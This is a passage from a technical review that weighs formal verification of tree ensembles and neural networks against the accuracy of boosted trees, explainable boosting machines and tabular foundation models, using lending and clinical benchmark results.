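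The researchers set a low threshold for what counted as a glitch, so many of the 771 may be harmless, but at least one was not. It was in a model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant, partly from a measure of dents in the cell outlines. More dents usually point towards cancer, but the researchers found a narrow range in which the predicted likelihood drops sharply and then jumps back up as the measure increases. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

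The table compares the recent tools for tree ensembles. The two in the lower rows measure how widespread a fault is, which takes more work than finding one example.

| Tool | Question | Ensembles | Features | Time limit per case | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SViM | Can this feature alone change a two-way decision? | 4–800 trees, average depth 4–8 | 8–22 | 3,600 s | 1,290 of 1,290 |
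| Vikriti | Does the output jump and return as this feature rises? | Up to 1,000 trees, depth up to 8 | Up to hundreds | 5,000 s | 1,037 of 1,061 |
| BoxQTE | For what share of inputs is the model fair or robust? | 50 trees, depth 3 | 6–20 | 600 s | 25 of 25 |
| XCount | How many regions of inputs are sensitive? | 10–100 trees, depth 3–6 | 8 or more | 1,800 s | 1,552 of 3,194 |

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) introduces BoxQTE and uses a broader definition of fairness than exact insensitivity. Two applicants x and x′ must get the same decision if they differ in a protected feature, every other feature i differs by at most a tolerance εᵢ, and the model's confidence in its decision about x exceeds κ. The tolerance matters because two real applicants rarely match on every other feature. The confidence threshold excludes borderline applicants,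 for whom a small change in income may rightly reverse the decision.

Running time depended heavily on the tolerance. BoxQTE checked gender in a dataset of law students in under a tenth of a second when the other features had to match exactly. When they could differ by a tenth of their range, it took 543 seconds with 17 tasks running in parallel. Its result is a share of all possible inputs, so a fault that covers 1% of them might affect no applicants or a fifth of them.

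Zhao and colleagues also provide some evidence that the structure of trees helps. They adapted a method designed for neural networks. It looks for a counterexample in a region, splits the region if it finds one, and certifies the region as fair if it does not. Three versions of this method reached an exact answer in five, six and nine of the 25 settings, while BoxQTE reached one in all 25 because it works directly with the ensemble's boxes. A network's decision boundary can be slanted, and smaller boxes only approximate a slanted boundary more closely. Measuring exactly how far a fault extends is therefore a more plausible advantage of trees than proof in general.

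Even with that advantage, measurement takes a lot of computation. XCount, by Naik and colleagues, finished fewer than half of its cases, although it only had to estimate each count to within 10% with 90% probability. Its success rate fell below 50% once an ensemble had more than 400 different thresholds. The next-best tool finished 721 cases. A bank whose ensemble has several hundred trees can therefore probably find out whether a protected feature ever changes a decision, but may not be able to find out how often it does.

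### Proofs about neural networks

Gerlach and colleagues write that exact robustness checks are generally possible for decision trees, despite the computation they require, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. This is a reasonable description of the largest networks, but people have verified many smaller ones. The broadest recent evidence comes from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which reports results for seven tools on 16 main benchmarks and nine additional ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 cases in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082.

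Tools such as α,β-CROWN bound each unit's output above and below with straight lines and carry these bounds through the network. For example, suppose a network outputs relu(z) − 0.5z, where z is a unit's input and lies between −1 and 1. Bounding the two terms separately gives an upper bound of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. But relu(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.5 on this range, so the output is at most 0.5z + 0.5 − 0.5z = 0.5, which is the true maximum.

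The lower bound is looser. Since relu(z) is at least 0, the output is at least −0.5, although its true minimum is 0. The tool can fix this by splitting the range at z = 0. The output is −0.5z below zero and 0.5z above zero, so it is never negative. Verifiers repeat such splits until the bounds are tight enough or time runs out. Graphics processors can process many pieces at once.

The networks in the main track ranged from about 100 parameters to 68 million, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since some of the largest had only two or five inputs that could vary. Most properties covered small changes around a known input, which is easier than covering every input. One benchmark covered every state of a control system, for networks with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Others included monotonicity, such as whether a network's estimate of an aircraft component's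 remaining life moves in the right direction when its readings shift by between 5% and 20%.

No benchmark used tabular data about people. The benchmark closest in size to a lending model was probably a pair of sentence classifiers, each with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Verifiers had 20 seconds per case to prove that a classifier gave the same answer for all inputs within given ranges. A small credit network could have similar dimensions, so its size would not rule out local proofs like these. This does not show whether a verifier could also prove that a protected column never affects any applicant's result.

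Researchers have also built tools that verify the fairness of neural networks. Naik and colleagues describe one that removes units that stay inactive and passes the smaller network to a logic solver, and another that reports what percentage of inputs it has certified as fair, found unfair, or left undecided. Athavale and colleagues developed a third, which approximates the network's final step with straight lines and checks fairness only for confident predictions. Zhao and colleagues, who took their definition of fairness from that work, write that methods for measuring the extent of unfairness existed for networks before any existed for tree ensembles. This counts against the claim that people can check only trees.

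These results may already be out of date, because the next competition was due to present its results in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

### Why the scores do not settle the comparison

SViM's perfect record does not show that trees are easier to verify than networks. Its test cases covered all possible inputs and ran on one processor core. Those with two possible decisions had at most 22 features, and the others had up to 784. Most competition cases covered only inputs close to a given one, often an image with thousands of values, and most tools ran on graphics processors. The competition also scores each tool against the best result on each benchmark, so a tool could get full marks without settling every case.

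Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani came closer to testing both kinds of model on the same tasks. They trained tree ensembles for aircraft collision detection and digit recognition, two tasks taken from research on neural networks. They also describe an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play the video game Pong and then extracted a decision tree from it. A standard solver proved properties of the tree within seconds, and the network was much harder to verify. This supports the case for a single tree, but an ensemble can lose most of that advantage.

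A lender would learn more from a direct comparison on its own data. It could train an ensemble and a network to the same accuracy on the same loans, then use a verifier for each to check whether higher debt ever lowers predicted risk. The two verifiers should get equally expensive hardware and equal time, and the lender should record proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately. Equal accuracy matters because a tiny network or an ensemble of five trees may be easy to verify but predict badly. Without such a comparison, the lender doesn't know how much verification time or hardware trees would save, if any, at the accuracy it needs.

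### When the output depends on a whole table

A trained ensemble is a fixed function of the applicant's row. A tabular foundation model computes f(x, D), where x is the applicant's row and D is the table of past loans that the lender supplies with the request. A different table gives a different decision rule, even though the network's weights stay fixed.

A small invented model of this kind predicts the chance of repayment as a weighted average of past outcomes, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. Each past loan gets the weight e^(−gap/10), where the gap is the absolute difference between the borrower's income and the applicant's. If the table holds two loans, one to a borrower with an income of 20 who defaulted and one to a borrower with an income of 40 who repaid, it can be proved that a higher income never lowers the prediction for any applicant. If the lender then adds a borrower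 with an income of 60 who defaulted, the prediction is 79% for an applicant with an income of 40 but 12% for one with an income of 60. The earlier proof holds only for the two-loan table.

The simplest useful proof would therefore fix D and cover every applicant x. This corresponds to a proof about a trained ensemble, except that the lender must repeat it whenever D changes. A stronger proof would also cover small changes to D, such as one wrongly recorded outcome or small errors in past incomes. With 10,000 past loans and 20 features, the verifier would have to consider changes to 200,000 feature values and 10,000 outcomes, as well as the applicant's own 20 values.

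A proof that covers every possible table of past loans would usually be the wrong goal. If the table shows people with higher incomes defaulting more often, the model should be able to predict that. The developer could guarantee monotonicity for all tables only by stopping the model from learning some patterns. Insensitivity is easier to guarantee, because the lender can again delete the protected column, this time from both the past loans and the applicant's row.

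The tree verifiers described above cannot produce even the simplest of these proofs, because the model does not divide its inputs into boxes with constant outputs. Some network verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, support transformers, the kind of network behind most tabular foundation models. However, none of the 25 competition benchmarks included a tabular foundation model. The transformer benchmark used two image models with two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept the models shallow and replaced one standard component because transformers are hard to verify. Support for the architecture is therefore weak evidence that a verifier could handle a full model with thousands of past loans as input.

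### What a successful run leaves open

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that robustness and a bound on the output are generally not enough to make a system safe. The same applies to lending. The three-tree ensemble is monotone in income for every possible applicant, yet it approves the example applicant and would refuse the same person with one child. A verifier would confirm the income property, but it would not detect the other problem unless the lender had it check for that too.

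A proof also does not show that the training data was sound, because a verifier examines only the trained model, not the loan records used to train it. If staff at one branch recorded late payments wrongly, the model may learn to refuse that branch's customers and could still pass tests for monotonicity and for insensitivity to race. Chandra and colleagues suspect, but have not yet tested, that most glitches arise where training data is scarce. If so, verification would be useful for finding gaps in the data.

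The verifier can also be wrong. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models*, a short paper from Linköping, compared VoTE with Silva, an independently developed tool. Both use abstract interpretation, following whole sets of inputs through the model at once, but they search in slightly different ways. They reported different levels of robustness, which led to the discovery of bugs in both. VoTE had bugs even though Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had argued that its method was simple enough for regulators to certify for safety-critical use. That simplicity may still make bugs easier to find.

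Network verifiers make mistakes too. Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 wrong results or missing counterexamples across three of the seven tools, 55 of them from a tool that relies on sampling and does not guarantee its proofs. They also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. When they allowed for a difference of one millionth, they accepted more counterexamples and the count rose to 495 across five tools, though the winning tool had none with or without this tolerance.

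The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It also includes logic puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks, to catch faulty tools. The organisers eventually want any verifier that reports no counterexample to supply a proof that another program can check. A lender whose verifier doesn't produce such proofs can run a second, independently written tool on the same model, as the Linköping comparison did, and investigate any disagreement.

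## What benchmarks show is lost by choosing trees

Choosing a tree ensemble because its behavior can be proved sacrifices accuracy if a neural network would have predicted better. For some years there seemed to be no such loss, because Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found in 2022 that tree-based models predicted better on average than neural networks across 45 medium-sized tables. By 2026, tabular foundation models had overtaken the best boosted trees on most small and medium-sized tables, usually by a small margin. The foundation models still did worse than conventional models on very large tables and on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital.

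### How the ranking changed

Researchers never fully agreed that trees were better than neural networks. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists three studies that favoured boosted trees and four that favoured networks. The studies used different datasets, and one used only five.

Jiang and colleagues tried to settle the question with a much larger collection of datasets. They downloaded 8,558 from three public sources and had a language model sort them and identify the column to predict in each. After removing duplicates and tables that were too easy or too hard, they had 3,030 left. They ran boosted trees, conventional networks and the 2025 version of TabPFN with default settings, and no kind of model performed best overall. TabPFN ran on only 1,815 of the tables, because its developers built it for at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

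This is good evidence that no kind of model is always best, but weak evidence about how large the gaps are, partly because a lender would normally tune a model before using it. The researchers also capped each numerical column at its 5th and 95th percentiles, so an applicant with more debt than 96% of the others looks the same as the one with the most debt, and these extreme cases may matter most in lending.

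TabArena (2025) has only 51 datasets, but its makers chose each one by hand, tuned the models extensively and repeated each test on several splits of the data. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), which analyses TabArena's published results, states that boosted trees remain competitive while foundation models and other deep networks dominate recent benchmark studies.

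The gaps between the best models can be very small. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) tested several models on 38 classification tables from TabArena. Tuned XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, had an average AUC of 0.860. The foundation models TabPFN-3 and the newer TabFM scored 0.861 and 0.867. On 25 tables from the 2022 collection by Grinsztajn and colleagues, XGBoost scored 0.856, TabPFN-3 0.841 and TabFM 0.875. These figures probably understate the foundation models' performance, because Cannistraci and Vogt gave them at most 3,000 labelled rows per table.

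These models' progress may come from how developers train them. As Baesens and colleagues describe in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, developers draw a random rule that links some columns to an outcome, generate a table from it and hide some of the outcomes. They then train the network to predict the hidden outcomes. After millions of such tables, the network has learned general patterns in how columns relate to outcomes. A boosted ensemble starts with no such knowledge, so it may need more of the lender's own loans to find the same pattern. The network's knowledge can also make its predictions worse if real borrowers' data do not resemble the synthetic tables. Baesens and colleagues did not test which part of the method produces the gains.

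TabPFN-3, the 2026 version, accepts up to a million rows if the table has no more than 200 columns. Its developer, Prior Labs, is in the business of tabular foundation models, so the technical report's finding that TabPFN-3 outperforms boosted trees needs independent confirmation. The credit-risk study by Baesens and colleagues, who declare no competing interests, provides some.

### Large tables and unseen groups

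Most benchmarks hold back randomly chosen rows for testing. That suits an analyst who looks for fraud among past transactions, because the test rows come from the same period as the training rows. An analyst who wants to stop fraud in new transactions should instead train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would mix later transactions into the training data. A hospital group that plans to use a model at a new site should hold back entire hospitals.

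*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark that covers all three situations. IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", the usual term for data that can be split at random. The researchers examined 1,128 datasets by hand and kept 142, each with 100 to a million training rows. They compared three foundation models with eight conventional ones, including boosted trees and networks trained separately on each table. They tried 25 settings for each conventional model but did not tune the foundation models.

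Foundation models were significantly better than all the others on half of the datasets. At least one of them matched the best conventional model on another 20%. Conventional models were clearly better on the remaining 42.

To find out what these 42 had in common, the researchers related the rank of the best foundation model to the properties of each dataset. The only properties that made a significant difference were having more than 100,000 training rows and testing on unseen groups. Testing on a later period made no significant difference once they controlled for size. Foundation models had seemed weak at predicting later periods largely because 57% of the datasets that tested this had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. On the 22 largest datasets, TabPFN-3 and another recent model, TabICLv2, fell far behind.

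The result for unseen groups is less certain because it depends partly on how the researchers prepared the data. They removed the column identifying the group when models had to predict for individual rows from new groups. Keeping that column changed the ranking considerably and made the TabPFN version they tested perform much better. They also found that splitting grouped data at random, as many earlier studies did, can badly distort the ranking, so a hospital can't rely on a random-split benchmark to choose a model for a new site.

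Conventional neural networks, especially one called RealMLP, also did well in these cases. They improved greatly with tuning and were among the leaders on large and grouped data. These results favour conventional models in general and give no special reason to choose trees.

Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, and two of them helped develop TabPFN-3. Two others helped develop TabICLv2. Their findings about the weaknesses of foundation models are more convincing because they run against the researchers' own interests.

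A commercial benchmark gives a similar picture but puts the limit on size lower. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* discusses TabBench V2, which the Paris company NeuralkAI runs on 189 classification tasks with random splits. The newest foundation models win about 83% of the tasks, judged by accuracy. NeuralkAI also offers a rule of thumb for choosing a model:

- Use foundation models for tables of up to 44,000 rows in which fewer than 15% of the columns are categories, such as occupation or region.
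- Use boosted trees for smaller tables with many category columns, and for larger tables with two possible outcomes.
- Use tuned networks for larger tables with many possible outcomes or very uneven ones.

Most loan decisions have two possible outcomes, so this rule would favour trees for any lender with more than 44,000 past loans. But such rules may not work on new tables. Herre and colleagues tested hundreds of dataset properties on the TabArena results and found none that was reliably associated with whether trees or networks did better. When they compared foundation models with all other models, one property passed their statistical checks, but using it to predict the winner on a new dataset worked no better than always guessing the more frequent winner. With only 51 datasets, they may have missed real patterns. TabArena also has few very large tables, so their result does not contradict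 BeyondArena's finding about size.

The table summarises the designs of the general benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Rows per dataset | Tuning of conventional models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 51 | About 750–150,000 | Extensive | Foundation models and other networks lead; trees remain competitive |
| OmniTabBench | 3,030 | 100–2 million | None | No overall winner |
| BeyondArena | 142 | 100–1 million for training | 25 settings per model | Foundation models do well up to 100,000 rows; conventional models lead on larger tables and unseen groups |
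| TabBench V2 | 189 | 100–150,000 | Tuned networks, combined XGBoost models | Foundation models win about 83% of tasks |

### Fourteen lending datasets

Baesens and colleagues give the most direct evidence for lenders. They compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets, each with 1,000 to 532,428 borrowers and a default rate between 6.7% and 40%. Two datasets are proprietary and the rest are public. They split each dataset at random into five parts and tested on each part in turn. They tried 20 settings for each method that needed tuning and used the foundation models without tuning.

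They also flagged every borrower who scored above a cutoff as a likely defaulter, choosing each model's cutoff to maximise its F1 score. F1 balances the share of defaulters a model catches against the share of its flags that are correct. The table gives averages across the 14 datasets.

| Model | Kind | AUC | Defaulters flagged | Flagged borrowers who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 0.764 | 67.5% | 46.0% |
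| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 0.760 | 67.8% | 45.2% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.750 | 65.5% | 44.1% |
| T2G-Former | Conventional network | 0.749 | 66.0% | 44.0% |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 0.739 | 64.8% | 42.2% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.725 | 72.6% | 42.9% |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 0.715 | 64.8% | 37.7% |

TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets, but its lead may be too small to matter. The researchers counted the two models as practically equivalent if their AUCs differed by less than 0.01. They estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better, a 43% probability that the two are equivalent, and almost no chance that CatBoost is better.

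CatBoost and the best conventional network had almost identical scores, so choosing CatBoost lost nothing here. XGBoost scored 0.024 below CatBoost, a larger gap than the one between CatBoost and TabPFN-3. Logistic regression scored 0.035 below CatBoost, which counts against Rudin's view that simple models often lose nothing significant on tabular data. However, logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models, because explainable boosting machines and distilled trees can fit nonlinear patterns that it misses.

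These results conflict with the rules about size. TabPFN-3 did better than CatBoost on seven of the eight lending datasets with more than 44,000 rows, and the exception has 307,511 rows. One possible reason for the conflict is that BeyondArena used stronger conventional models, combining several tuned versions of each. The gains on large lending datasets were also sometimes tiny, such as 0.2% on one with 80,000 borrowers and 0.4% on one with 150,000, but the largest relative gain of all, 5.9%, came on one with 100,000.

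In the three of the 14 datasets that had more than 99 columns, the researchers also replaced the columns with at most 99 weighted mixtures of them. Trees split on one column at a time, so this step may have put them at a disadvantage, although the one dataset on which CatBoost did better is among these three.

Two limits of the study matter more to a lender. All the tests used random splits, so they do not show which model would do better in a recession that came after the training data. Lending records also usually show repayment only for accepted applicants, so a benchmark built on them can't measure how well a model predicts repayment by people whom earlier models or loan officers refused.

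### From AUC to loans

CatBoost's AUC of 0.750 means that it correctly orders 7,500 of 10,000 pairs, each made up of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid. TabPFN-3 correctly orders 7,640, or 140 more.

Lenders, though, judge each applicant against a cutoff rather than comparing applicants in pairs. The last two columns of the table allow a rough estimate of how the choice of model would change their decisions. If 22,000 of 100,000 applicants would default, which is close to the average rate in the study, a lender using TabPFN-3 would refuse about 14,840 of the defaulters and 17,410 people who would have repaid, based on the model's average figures. On the same basis, a lender using CatBoost would refuse about 14,410 defaulters and 18,280 people who would have repaid. The lender using CatBoost would therefore approve about 430 more people who default and refuse about 870 more who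 would have repaid. This is only an illustration, since it applies averages from 14 different datasets to a single lender.

These losses matter to the people involved, but they are small compared with the errors both models make. More than half of the people each model flags would have repaid. Replacing CatBoost with TabPFN-3 would spare about one in twenty of the people CatBoost wrongly refuses.

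The ranking also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. A model that gave every borrower half of the true risk would still rank them perfectly. Baesens and colleagues therefore compared the average predicted risk in each dataset with the share of borrowers who defaulted. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. CatBoost predicted too many on average, by 1.27 points, although the direction varied between datasets. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points on average.

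For a lender with 100,000 loans, underpredicting the default rate by 1.42 percentage points means 1,420 unpredicted defaults. If each loan is for €10,000 and the lender loses half of it on a default, that comes to €7.1 million in unexpected losses on €1 billion of lending. Overpredicting the rate by 1.27 points means 1,270 predicted defaults that never happen. The lender would then set aside too much money, and it would probably refuse some safe applicants if it approves only those below a fixed level of risk.

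TabPFN-3's probabilities were too low on average, but they were still closer to the outcomes overall than CatBoost's. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.125, compared with 0.133 for CatBoost.

Lenders can often correct such a bias after training. One method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that converts each score into a probability matching past default rates. Because the curve always rises, it leaves the ranking unchanged and preserves any proof that the model is monotone. But fitting the curve requires enough past defaults, and Baesens and colleagues leave open how well the correction works when defaults are few or the economy changes.

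A bank can mostly ignore this bias if it uses a model only to decide which applicants to examine first, but not if it uses the probabilities to calculate its reserves. The researchers suggest that some might prefer CatBoost for calculating reserves because it predicts too many defaults, which is the more cautious error. This is a reason to choose a particular model or correct it, whether or not trees are easier to verify.

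### Hospital data

Trees have their largest lead on clinical tables, but that lead is also the least certain. Cannistraci and Vogt tested models on eight medical datasets while studying how far they could shrink foundation models. They tuned XGBoost with 30 settings and repeated each test on three random splits. The table gives the AUC for five of the datasets. It omits the other three because all four models scored at least 0.988 on them, leaving little to compare.

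| Dataset | Rows | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabPFN-3 | TabFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 270 | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.828 | 0.844 | 0.842 | 0.844 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 9,105 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.984 |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | 26,538 | 0.819 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.811 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 30,000 | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.771 |

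In the two intensive-care datasets, the models predict which patients will die. A model orders a pair of patients correctly when it gives the one who died a higher risk than the one who survived. On eICU, XGBoost orders 510 more pairs per 10,000 correctly than TabPFNv2, the 2025 version of TabPFN. It leads TabPFN-3 by 330 pairs and TabFM by 210. On MIMIC-III, it leads TabFM by only 80. Newer foundation models have closed much of the gap, but XGBoost still has the highest score on both datasets.

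The comparison was unequal, however, because the foundation models received at most 3,000 labelled rows, while the training part of MIMIC-III has about 18,000. Cannistraci and Vogt mention no such limit for XGBoost. On tables with more than 3,000 rows, their scores for foundation models were 0.007 to 0.029 lower than TabArena's public results, a gap they attribute partly to the row limit. Without that limit, TabFM might match or overtake XGBoost on MIMIC-III, so these results do not show that trees are better for intensive care in general.

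The foundation models lead on the small datasets, but chance could explain some of the difference. The heart dataset's test set has only 54 patients. XGBoost's score on that dataset had a standard deviation of 0.041 across splits, which is larger than its gap to any of the three foundation models.

None of these tests shows how a model would perform at a new hospital. No intensive-care patient appeared in both the training and test data, but eICU pools records from several hospitals, and patients from the same hospital could appear in both. A hospital outside the dataset may use different equipment or admit sicker patients. BeyondArena's results suggest that conventional models may hold up better in such cases, but a hospital would have to test this on its own records.

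Boosted trees are also more practical for some hospitals because they run quickly on ordinary processors. TabFM has about 1.6 billion parameters, which may be too many for a small local server.

### Where trees are costly

The loss is clearest for lenders with little data. Baesens and colleagues cut nine of the larger lending datasets down to different sizes and ran the models without tuning. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.700, compared with 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. With 30,000 loans, the gap between TabPFN-3 and CatBoost shrank from 0.023 to 0.009. A bank that has just launched a product would therefore give up about 230 correctly ordered pairs per 10,000 by choosing CatBoost, while an established lender would give up about 90.

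TabPFN-3's relative gains over CatBoost were also much higher on two datasets that were small to begin with than on most of the larger ones. The gain was 4.4% on a dataset of 1,225 loans and 4.5% on one of 5,960.

Trees also fall further behind neural networks when defaults are rare. The researchers removed defaulters from six large datasets until only 0.25% of the remaining borrowers had defaulted. TabPFN-3 then scored 0.718 and CatBoost 0.683, a difference of 350 correctly ranked pairs per 10,000. The gap was only about 120 pairs when 15% of borrowers defaulted. At the 0.25% rate, CatBoost also scored slightly below logistic regression, which reached 0.689.

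The size of this effect is uncertain. CatBoost ran with its standard settings, and tuning might have helped it cope with so few defaults. There were also very few defaulters left for training and testing. The smallest of the six datasets covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, and at a default rate of 0.25% it would have only about 59 defaulters, or 12 in each test set. Real portfolios with few defaults, such as loans to large companies, may also differ from consumer loans in ways that deleting defaulters cannot reproduce.

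The gap is wider again when lenders predict how much they will lose after a default. The researchers compared 27 methods on seven datasets, using R², the share of the variation in losses that a model accounts for. TabPFN-3 scored 0.537 and CatBoost 0.487. On a defaulted loan of €10,000, the average error in the predicted loss would be about €1,550 with TabPFN-3 and €1,730 with CatBoost. TabPFN-3 did better on every dataset except the largest, which has 58,862 loans, and its largest relative gain was on the smallest, which has 594. These predictions mainly affect the bank's reserves and prices, so errors in them do less direct harm to applicants than wrongful refusals would.

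A lender with tens of thousands of past loans and a reasonable number of defaults gives up little accuracy by choosing trees, if it uses a good tree program. It may give up none on tables with hundreds of thousands of rows or in predictions about unseen groups, where tuned trees and conventional networks both do well. Lenders give up the most accuracy on small or new portfolios, rare outcomes and estimates of loss size, so they would need a stronger reason to insist on trees in those cases.

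All these comparisons probably understate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an ensemble that can be verified, because the researchers tuned their trees for accuracy alone. In BeyondArena, the best tree results combine several tuned versions of a model. Each version is itself an average of copies trained on different parts of the data, usually eight. If each copy had 500 trees, a single version would have 4,000, five times as many as the largest ensembles that SViM has verified. A lender that wants a proof may have to settle for a much smaller ensemble, and none of these benchmarks measured how much less accurate it would be.

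## Experiments that seek accuracy and checkability together

A lender has options besides the most accurate network and an ensemble small enough for a verifier. Researchers have built models that people can read in full, trained boosted trees to imitate foundation models, and designed networks that always satisfy a chosen property. A lender can also use a network to score applicants and a simple rule to turn the score into a decision. On lending data, the best readable models come close to boosted trees in accuracy. They do much worse on some other tabular datasets, and foundation models probably still beat them by a small margin.

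### Why a simple model may be accurate enough

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The theoretical basis for her view is the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best.

Lending shows why the Rashomon set can be large. Two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes because one loses a job. No model can predict that from the file, so many different formulas fit the past loans about equally well. In the 2025 article, Rudin argues that this noise produces the many good models. Rudin divides the Rashomon set into balls of models that make similar predictions. If simple models can approximate complex ones closely enough, every ball contains at least one simple model. A larger set has room for more separate balls, so it contains more models that are both simple and accurate.

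The argument needs enough noise and a simple class that can imitate the complex one, so it gives no guarantee for a particular table. Someone also has to find the simple model. Rudin describes programs that minimise the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases. This search is hard in the worst case, but a program called CORELS solved it in under a minute for re-arrest data from Florida. Its model predicts re-arrest for three groups:

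- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

This three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 factors. Anyone reading the list can see that it uses sex, which a court might want to forbid. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that three rules can match a boosted ensemble.

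Rudin suggests measuring the margin from the accuracy of the best boosted trees. If a foundation model is more accurate than those trees, measuring from its accuracy instead raises the standard, and some simple models no longer meet it.

### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a boosted ensemble in which each tree may use only one feature, or one of a few chosen pairs of features. The trees that use only income add up to a single curve, which shows how many points the model gives for each income. A thousand trees on ten features therefore reduce to ten curves, plus a small chart for each chosen pair. The three-tree ensemble from the loan example has this form, with a curve for income, a curve for contract length and a chart for income and children. Rudin's objection to large ensembles does not apply here, because a reader never has to look at the separate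 trees.

The curves also make some proofs easy. To check that a higher income never lowers the score, a program takes each step in the income curve and adds the smallest change that each pair involving income could make there. Each pair has a different second feature, so all the worst cases can occur in the same applicant and the answer is exact. The earlier proof that the three-tree ensemble is monotone in income worked in much the same way.

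It is harder to prove that a feature can never move someone from a clear approval to a clear refusal. Such a move is possible only if the other features' curves can add up to a total within a narrow range. Deciding whether they can is essentially the problem that Varshney and colleagues proved NP-hard for trees with one split each, because those trees add up to curves of this kind. If the model has no terms for pairs of features and the lender rounds every curve to whole points, a program can quickly check by listing all the totals the other features can reach.

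Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, including EBMs, in *TabArena*. The table gives the AUC on seven of their datasets, with one tuned setting per model. The last column shows the best result from any neural network, including foundation models from early 2025, some of which ran without tuning.

| Dataset | Rows | Linear model | EBM | CatBoost | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
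| German credit | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Home-equity credit lines | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Credit cards in Taiwan | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 5,910 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 768 | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| Coupons offered to drivers | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.843 | 0.851 |

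On the four consumer-credit datasets in the first rows, the EBM trails CatBoost by 0.004 on average, while logistic regression trails it by 0.023. Most of logistic regression's shortfall on lending data therefore comes from fitting only straight-line effects, and a lender can recover that part with a model that people can still read. The EBM's largest gap, on German credit, is smaller than the spread of about 0.02 between test splits.

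Rudin reports a similar result from a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well as the black boxes. Rudin helped to build one that won a prize, an additive model, which is a sum of curves like an EBM without pairwise terms.

This does not hold for the coupon data, where the EBM scores 0.036 below CatBoost, probably because a driver's response depends on several circumstances at once. The EBM also does much worse on a medical dataset of 1,014 patients classified into three levels of maternal risk. Judging by average log loss, the EBM gave the correct level a typical probability of 57%, compared with 63% for CatBoost and 67% for the foundation model TabDPT. Across all 51 datasets, the ratings imply that tuned CatBoost would beat a tuned EBM about 80% of the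 time. These results slightly overstate the EBM's performance, because some of its training runs were allowed to exceed the time limit.

As in BeyondArena, the scores of conventional models come from averaging several copies of each model, in this case eight. Averaging need not make an EBM harder to read, because averaging the curves of eight EBMs gives a single EBM whose predictions are nearly the same as the average of the eight.

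Rudin would object that a benchmark keeps the data fixed. In Rudin's work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. This is a good reason to build a readable model first, but a weaker reason to deploy one, since a boosted ensemble could also learn from the corrected data.

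### Readable models against foundation models

A better competitor can shrink the Rashomon set, as happens on the Polish bankruptcy data. With a margin of 0.01, the EBM is in the set when CatBoost is the best model compared, but adding TabPFNv2, which scored 0.979, excludes the EBM.

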